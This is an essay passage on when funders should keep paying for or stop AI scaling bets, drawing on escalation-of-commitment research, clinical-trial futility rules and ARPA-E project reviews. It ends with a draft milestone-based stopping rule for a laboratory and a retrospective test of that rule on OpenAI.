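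Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how a field loses its variety. In his simulations, scientists choose between two treatments and see some of their colleagues' results. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner, but more often on the worse treatment, because early bad luck put everyone off the better one at once. He compared this with research on stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect appears only when the treatments are hard to tell apart, so it supports keeping a few alternatives going only while the evidence is unclear.

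AI itself is a mixed example. Koch and Peterson call the field a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. They found that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, grew at the expense of other approaches, and that judging work by benchmark scores discouraged researchers from exploring. But they also conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up much of its freedom to explore. Any harm from concentrating on one approach will appear only if scaling stops producing gains and few people know how to do anything else.

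Some money is going to alternatives to scaling. Transformer reports that World Labs and AMI Labs, which build systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and Ineffable Intelligence, whose models would learn by trial and error without imitating people, each raised $1 billion or more in 2026. Together with two smaller companies, they raised about $3.3 billion, less than half a percent of what the four largest builders plan to spend that year. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the big companies' data centres also serve ordinary customers and their own laboratories work on some of the same ideas. Still, $100 million would add very little to spending on scaling, while it would make a funder a major backer of almost any alternative.

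### Paying for the bet, or planning for its success

A strategist such as a minister, hospital director or army planner may never have to decide whether to build a data centre, but she has to decide what to do if someone else's works. Preparing usually costs far less than building. The same condition applies, but c is now the cost of preparation and V is the harm it would prevent or the gain it would allow.

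Suppose a breakthrough would cost an unprepared government $50 billion, and spending $20 million a year on training, monitoring and draft emergency rules would avoid that loss. If a sound programme takes two years on average to produce the breakthrough, preparing is worthwhile while the official in charge puts the probability that the programme is sound above 0.02/(0.5 × 50), or 0.08%. Starting from 50%, she should keep preparing through about 14 years without a breakthrough. The funder who wanted a payoff of ten times her yearly cost should have stopped paying after 2.8 years.

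People often treat the answer to one of these decisions as the answer to the other. Someone who judged in November 2024 that the next giant training run was a bad investment might well have been right, but if he had concluded that he could ignore AI, he would have been unprepared for the coding and mathematical abilities that arrived within two years. A minister who takes those abilities seriously may conclude that her country has to build its own computing centres, when access to other people's models and staff who can use them might be enough. She needs a further reason to build, such as a fear that foreign suppliers will cut her country off.

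The strategist also has to plan for the case where the technology works but the investment fails. A hospital that runs its records through one AI company's model needs a way to switch if that company goes bankrupt, however good the model is. Keeping its data in a form that another system can read would also help if prices rose sharply or the company withdrew the product, so the hospital can prepare without predicting which of these will happen.

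## Do stopping rules set in advance work, and what would one for scaling look like?

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which funding shrinks or ends. A funder writes it while she can still easily imagine being wrong. Later, she may keep paying for a breakthrough even if her own calculations show she should stop. By then she has usually told colleagues, voters or shareholders that the money was well spent, and the laboratory has another model on the way. Such rules have a mixed record, and how well they work depends heavily on who applies them.

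### Throwing good money after bad

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company in trouble. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for new products, and the other half were told someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They were then asked to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while the chosen division averaged less than $10 million in each of the other three groups.

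Staw called this escalation of commitment, meaning that people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Even if a struggling division needs more cash, that doesn't explain why it mattered who had made the first choice.

Later experiments have made this result look less secure. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's story to 365 people. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice. However, the replication left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and this may have mattered if people escalate to justify themselves. The replication tracker FORRT lists this attempt as failed and another as mixed, and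 *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled decades of such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. The factors they found to increase commitment included personal responsibility and money already spent. But journals have long preferred positive results to null ones, and a meta-analysis inherits the biases of the studies it pools.

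A funder can prepare for the problem without settling whether psychological bias causes it. The young drug companies described earlier could push weak drugs into further trials even without such a bias, because their managers had only one real prospect.

### Rules that managers write for themselves

Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several remedies in 1992. Participants committed less to a failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, or if the experimenters had made failure less threatening. Commitment also fell when participants expected others to judge how carefully they decided, but tended to rise when they expected to be judged on results. Two later experiments found no effect of either kind of accountability, and the second used a stronger treatment and more participants.

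There is also evidence that conflicts with the finding about targets. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found in experiments that senior executives had a strong tendency to stay with failing products. Of the five remedies tested, better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to a decision rule they had written themselves.

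The Cyc team's 1985 promise to rethink its project is the closest evidence of how a laboratory's own promise to reconsider might fare. It lapsed when the team stopped using the encyclopedia as its yardstick.

Another remedy is to give the later decision to somebody who didn't make the first one. Most of the earlier evidence came from students, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this inside a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. They found conditional support for it, but none for another popular suggestion, lowering the risk that a project will fail.

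### Clinical trials: the chance of still succeeding

Medicine has more experience with stopping rules than any other field. A trial can end early for futility, meaning the treatment probably won't show a benefit even if the trial runs to its planned size. Researchers measure this with conditional power, the probability of a statistically significant result at the end, given the data so far.

The calculation depends on an assumption about the patients still to come, and that assumption can decide the answer. Suppose researchers measure a drug's effect with a score that must reach 1.96 at the end. They planned the trial so that the score will average 3.24 if the drug works as hoped, which gives them a 90% chance of success. Halfway through, the drug has shown only 13% of the hoped-for effect. The first half contributes 0.21 to the final score, so the second half must contribute at least 1.75.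 If the drug works as hoped, the second half will contribute 1.62 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the conditional power is 43%. If the present trend continues, the second half will contribute 0.21 on average, and the conditional power is 1.5%.

A believer and a sceptic could therefore agree on the rule "stop below 15%", look at the same data, and disagree about whether to stop. The rule has to specify which assumption to use. For scaling, that is either the laboratory's original forecast or the trend since investment began.

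*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 trials that stopped for futility. In 38, the researchers had planned at least one early look at the data, but 30 of the 52 had no preset rule, guideline or other criterion for stopping. An independent monitoring board advised the investigators to stop in 30 trials, and in 15 others the report didn't say who had decided. Walter and colleagues calculated the conditional power where they could and concluded that most of the stops were probably reasonable.

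This evidence is more encouraging about boards than about written rules. It covers only trials that stopped, so it can't show how many others should have. In an earlier survey of 894 trial protocols, only 38 included an early look for futility. Researchers ended 46 of the trials early for benefit or futility, and in 37 of those the decision wasn't based on a formal analysis or rule.

A stopping rule set in advance worked as intended in *The STOP COVID 2 Study*, which tested the antidepressant fluvoxamine on people with Covid at home. The planners expected 16.5% of participants to get seriously worse, but by May 2021, with 527 of a planned 880 enrolled, only 5% had. The board let the statistician see which patients had received the drug, and he put the conditional power, the chance that the completed trial would show a statistically significant benefit, at 5%. That met the team's condition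 for stopping. The team could have argued for continuing, because with so few bad outcomes the trial was too small to detect a real benefit. But the board and the team worked out that they would need several thousand more participants and decided that this wasn't feasible. Recruitment ended that month.

### Stopping something that works

*Stopping clinical trials early for futility* applied futility tests to data from finished cancer trials in the order the data had come in. Halfway to the planned number of events, the tests could have ended four of the five trials of treatments that turned out to have no benefit. In three of those, stopping would have saved between 4 and 40 months. But at some point the tests could also have ended all four trials of moderately effective treatments that went on to show worthwhile benefits, in some cases after only a quarter of the patients had joined.

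Checking later reduces this mistake. In *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, a rule that stopped trials with less than a 30% chance of success would have stopped no trials at the halfway point. After 70% of the patients, it would have stopped 11 of 24, and none of those 11 succeeded. Stopping then saves less, because the researchers have already spent most of the money.

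*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes a proposal by Freidlin and colleagues for when to start checking whether a trial should stop early for lack of benefit. They suggest waiting until a result in the wrong direction would be enough to rule out the hoped-for effect. That point comes about 37% of the way through a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, and about 49% of the way through one with an 80% chance. By then, only about 2.5% of drugs that work as hoped would show a result in the wrong direction, compared with half of useless ones. Earlier results are weaker evidence because more drugs that work as hoped would show a result in the wrong direction, about 15% of them a tenth of the way through a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

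In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, after a planned interim analysis predicted that they were unlikely to succeed. The analysis pooled data from both trials, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Six months later, Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined by 1.35 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.74 points on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

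Doctors argued for years about whether the drug worked, and Biogen dropped it in 2024, so it isn't clear that stopping the trials was a mistake. But the rule was weak because the pooled analysis treated two trials as if they were measuring the same thing, and their results differed. A funder who averages a laboratory's coding scores with its sales could make the same error.

A monitoring committee's advice to stop doesn't have to be binding. In the protocol for a urinary infection trial, *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy*, an independent statistician gives the data to a monitoring committee once half the patients have joined. The committee recommends stopping if the chance of success has fallen below 5%. The investigators make the final decision, but they have to explain in writing if they reject the advice.

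### ARPA-E: judgement every three months

The US energy research agency ARPA-E decides case by case whether to stop a project. It funds risky technology projects, with an average award of $2.3 million, and its program directors review each one every quarter. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover.

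Program directors ended only 25 of 440 projects early, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. Nearly all of the 25 were rated red at the end. But 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so a rule that stopped a project at its first red rating would have ended about seven times as many. After a red quarter, 29% of projects moved up to yellow the next quarter and 5% to green. Some projects had several red quarters in a row and still finished. The National Academies argue against a fixed limit of two red quarters because it could force a director to end a project whose lead researcher, for example, had been ill for a few months.

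Some of these recoveries may be less impressive than they look. Program directors can add or delete milestones along the way, and did so in at least 45% of projects. If a target proves too ambitious, they may lower or remove it, and the rating can then improve without any technical progress. They also make targets harder when a team meets them easily, which a fixed contract wouldn't allow.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with a shortened timeline or reduced budget were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up the same size. That could mean that staff cut the right projects, or that the cuts themselves made early results less likely. Without a comparison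 group, we can't tell which.

The data also allow a rough test of whether a new program director is more likely to stop a project than the one who started it. Directors usually serve three years, so 70% of projects changed hands at least once. Those projects were no more likely to end early than the rest. Only 25 projects ended early, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected, but the result doesn't support the hope that a new director is enough to get projects stopped.

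### Against fixed rules

People write stopping rules before they know much. The fluvoxamine team's guess about how many patients would get worse was three times too high. A funder writing a stopping rule for scaling in 2023 would naturally have based it on pre-training, but a year later the largest gains were coming from reinforcement learning and thinking time.

Fixed dates can also end work that is sound but slow. Holding the laser fusion scientists to their 2012 deadline would have saved a great deal of money, but it would have ended a programme that reached ignition ten years later.

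A laboratory can also meet a milestone by training on problems that resemble the test, or by picking a target it already expects to reach. Either way, the rule no longer separates good programmes from bad ones.

The economist Gustavo Manso distinguishes improving a known technology from exploring for a new one. Strict rules and short deadlines suit improvement, while exploration needs long horizons and tolerance of early failure. Scaling includes both. Loss falls with compute along a known curve, so a funder can hold a laboratory strictly to that curve. Getting from lower loss to new abilities is closer to exploration, so a funder should allow more time and tolerate more early failure there.

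### What a second chance costs

A small calculation helps weigh the objections. Suppose a sound programme meets each milestone with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. A funder who stops at the first miss ends 20% of sound programmes and 70% of unsound ones at the first milestone. If she waits for two misses in a row, she ends 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of sound programmes and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of unsound ones at the second milestone.

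Longer programmes widen the difference, because every milestone is another chance to fail. The table covers five milestones.

| Rule | Sound programmes ended | Unsound programmes ended | Milestones paid for, on average, if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first miss | 67% | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Stop after two misses in a row | 13% | 86% | 3.1 |
| Stop after three misses in all | 6% | 84% | 4.0 |

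Stopping at the first miss would end two-thirds of the programmes that deserved to continue. Stopping after three misses best separates sound programmes from unsound ones, but it costs nearly three times as much for each unsound programme.

Whether to give a programme a second chance after it misses a milestone depends on how much a sound programme is worth. Suppose that 50 of 100 programmes are sound, and that 10 sound and 35 unsound ones will miss the first milestone. Funding all 45 to try the next one costs 45 instalments and rescues the eight sound programmes that meet it. The second chance is therefore worthwhile only if a sound programme is worth more than about 5.6 instalments, even before counting what the funder will later lose on unsound programmes that get through. If only 20 of the 100 are sound and the miss rates are the same, the figure is about 19 instalments. A funder who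 starts out doubtful should therefore allow fewer misses than one who starts out confident.

The calculation treats the two misses as independent. If one late shipment of chips causes both, the second miss adds no evidence, and the rule should count them as one.

A stopping rule works less well if laboratories can train for the milestone test. If a laboratory with an unsound programme can raise its chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7 this way, stopping at the first miss ends 20% of sound programmes and only 30% of unsound ones. Stopping after two misses in a row ends 4% of sound programmes and 9% of unsound ones, so requiring a second miss does not fix the problem.

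Having outside examiners check the excuses for a missed milestone can be more useful than waiting for a second milestone. Suppose 20% of sound programmes and 70% of unsound ones miss the first milestone, and the examiners accept three in four excuses from sound programmes and one in four from unsound ones. Stopping at the first miss without an accepted excuse then ends 5% of sound programmes and 52.5% of unsound ones. That is about as good as waiting for two misses, and the funder can decide one milestone sooner. But if the examiners accept three in four excuses from all programmes, the rule ends only 17.5% of the unsound ones.

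### Conditions and bets already in public

AI companies have published conditions for stopping, though the best known concern danger rather than poor returns. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Companies write these rules themselves and can revise them, as Anthropic has done several times.

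Some investors release money in steps. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of computing into use. This milestone tests only the first link of the chain, from money to compute, so OpenAI could have met it in full even if nobody wanted its models.

Sceptics and believers have made bets that come closer to testing abilities. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage should have accepted those odds only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91%. Some of the tasks are easy to judge, such as turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, but others aren't, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer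 prize.

An older bet shows why it matters who judges the result. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that larger image generators would stop muddling the details of complicated scenes within three years. They agreed on five descriptions, and a model had to get at least three right, with ten tries at each. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after people questioned whether the pictures matched the descriptions. In 2025 he announced that newer models had met the terms. He had titled his post "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but his win did not show that size was the reason, because the models had also changed in other ways by then.

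In 2024, Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept, which proves little because he may have had reasons other than doubt about the forecast. But a funder can ask a laboratory's chief executive to stake part of their pay on the forecast they present.

### A draft rule

The rule below is for a funder who agrees in January 2027 to pay for a laboratory's next models in instalments. The thresholds are illustrative, and she should set her own so that the laboratory gives itself about an 80% chance of meeting each one and a well-informed sceptic gives it about 30%. A milestone isn't worth checking if both would put the chance at 80%.

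| Link | Measure | By 30 June 2028 | By 31 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money buys compute | Size of the largest finished training run, compared with the laboratory's largest before 2027 | 3 times | 10 times |
| Compute lowers loss | Final loss, compared with a forecast lodged before the run | At most 0.05 above | At most 0.05 above |
| Lower loss brings abilities: scale alone | Lead on 500 unpublished tasks over a smaller model trained by the same methods | 5 points, with 3 times the compute | 10 points, with 10 times the compute |
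| Lower loss brings abilities: all methods | Share of those tasks that the laboratory's best model solves, starting from 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Abilities make useful products | Time that workers save in a randomised trial | 10% | 10% |
| Products make profit | Operating loss as a share of revenue, counting pay in shares | No check | At most 25% |

Some of these numbers are based on earlier results. The Delphi team's loss forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, so 0.05 leaves room for an ordinary error. For a model that starts at 20%, the average gain that Mertens and colleagues measured implies a rise of about 15 points for ten times the compute, while their figure for the larger models implies about 9. The 10-point threshold lies between the two. The test has 500 tasks because luck would typically move the score by about two points, compared with about three on a test of 200.

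The table has two rows for abilities because a funder who buys chips and a funder who backs a laboratory are making different bets. If the larger model barely beats its smaller sibling while the laboratory's best model improves quickly, the progress is coming from methods, and funding should go there.

| Link | Excuses allowed | Judge | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money buys compute | Late chips or power, with delivery records | Technical auditor | Pause the next instalment until the run is finished | Shrink the budget to what the laboratory can install |
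| Compute lowers loss | A fault in the run, confirmed by an audit | Outside engineers | Pause, and pay only for the audit and a small repeat run | Stop larger pre-training runs |
| Abilities: scale alone | Unfinished post-training, for up to six months | Organisation that wrote the tasks | Shift a third of the next instalment to other methods | Stop paying for scale alone |
| Abilities: all methods | A grading error, confirmed by hand | The same organisation | Shrink the next instalment by half | Stop |
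| Useful products | Tools more than a year old, or workers with less than a month's practice | University team | Shift money from training to products | Shrink the next instalment by half |
| Profit | The cost of training unreleased models, if earlier ones have earned back theirs | Accounting firm | Shrink: sign no new contracts that the laboratory can't cancel | Stop, if the target is still missed a year later |

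A check on a scaling plan is informative only if the earlier steps it depends on happened. If the laboratory never trained the larger model, its scores can't show what a larger model can do, just as an early look at a drug trial can't rule out the hoped-for effect. The laboratory then has to explain why the compute is missing instead.

The laboratory can use each excuse once. If it offers one that isn't on the list, the judge should ask the earlier questions about an independent check and a date, and reject the excuse if the laboratory can't answer them. The funder and the laboratory should share the judge's fee, and neither should be able to dismiss the judge without the other's agreement. The funder may overrule a verdict, but she has to publish her reasons, as the investigators in the infection trial must. The organisation that wrote the tasks should replace them after each check, to make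 it harder to train for the next check.

### Three years earlier

Moving all the dates back three years gives a rule signed in January 2024, with checks in June 2025 and December 2026. OpenAI is the natural company to test it on, because it had the most public disappointments.

GPT-4.5 would have passed the compute test because it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI didn't publish the final loss or a forecast of it, so outsiders can't check the second link.

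GPT-4.5 would probably have missed the target in the test of scale alone. It disappointed in mathematics and science, though it was roughly on the trend of Meta's Llama models. To settle whether it was a miss, OpenAI would have needed to train a smaller model by the same methods. Under the draft rule, a miss would have led the funder to move a third of the next instalment to other methods. Laboratories were already making that shift, and it brought new abilities.

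The test of all methods would have gone well. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, and scores on real software problems also rose. Neither benchmark is the unpublished test that the rule requires, but gains this large are hard to explain by training for those benchmarks alone.

A harsher rule, such as stopping at the first miss, would have made a funder leave too early, in spring 2025, before the fastest progress in mathematics so far. If she had waited for two misses in a row but counted every release, she would still have stopped in August 2025, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed people. The draft rule wouldn't have counted GPT-5 as a test of scale, because its training run was smaller.

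AI would have failed the first usefulness check, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial were slower with it, and the funder would have moved money from training into products. By the second check, METR's newer estimate of an 18% gain would have cleared the threshold, but the uncertainty range still included zero. The judge would have had to decide whether a best estimate was enough, so the contract should specify that before the trial starts.

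The two leading laboratories would have had different results on the profit test. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss, counting pay in shares, was about 3% of revenue, while OpenAI's was about 135%. OpenAI could have used the allowed excuse only by showing the accountants that its released models had earned back what they cost. Otherwise the funder would have kept paying for research but refused to back new computing contracts that OpenAI couldn't cancel.

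This test makes the rule look better than it should, because its author already knew about reasoning models and GPT-5 when choosing what to measure. A funder writing the rule in January 2024 would probably have left out the row for all methods, and the outcome would then have depended on what she had agreed to do after one miss. It is too early to judge the restriction on OpenAI's contracts. If OpenAI's revenue reaches the $105 billion it forecasts for 2027, the rule will have held the company back at a bad moment. If revenue stays near $50 billion, the funder will have avoided paying for machines that had too few customers.
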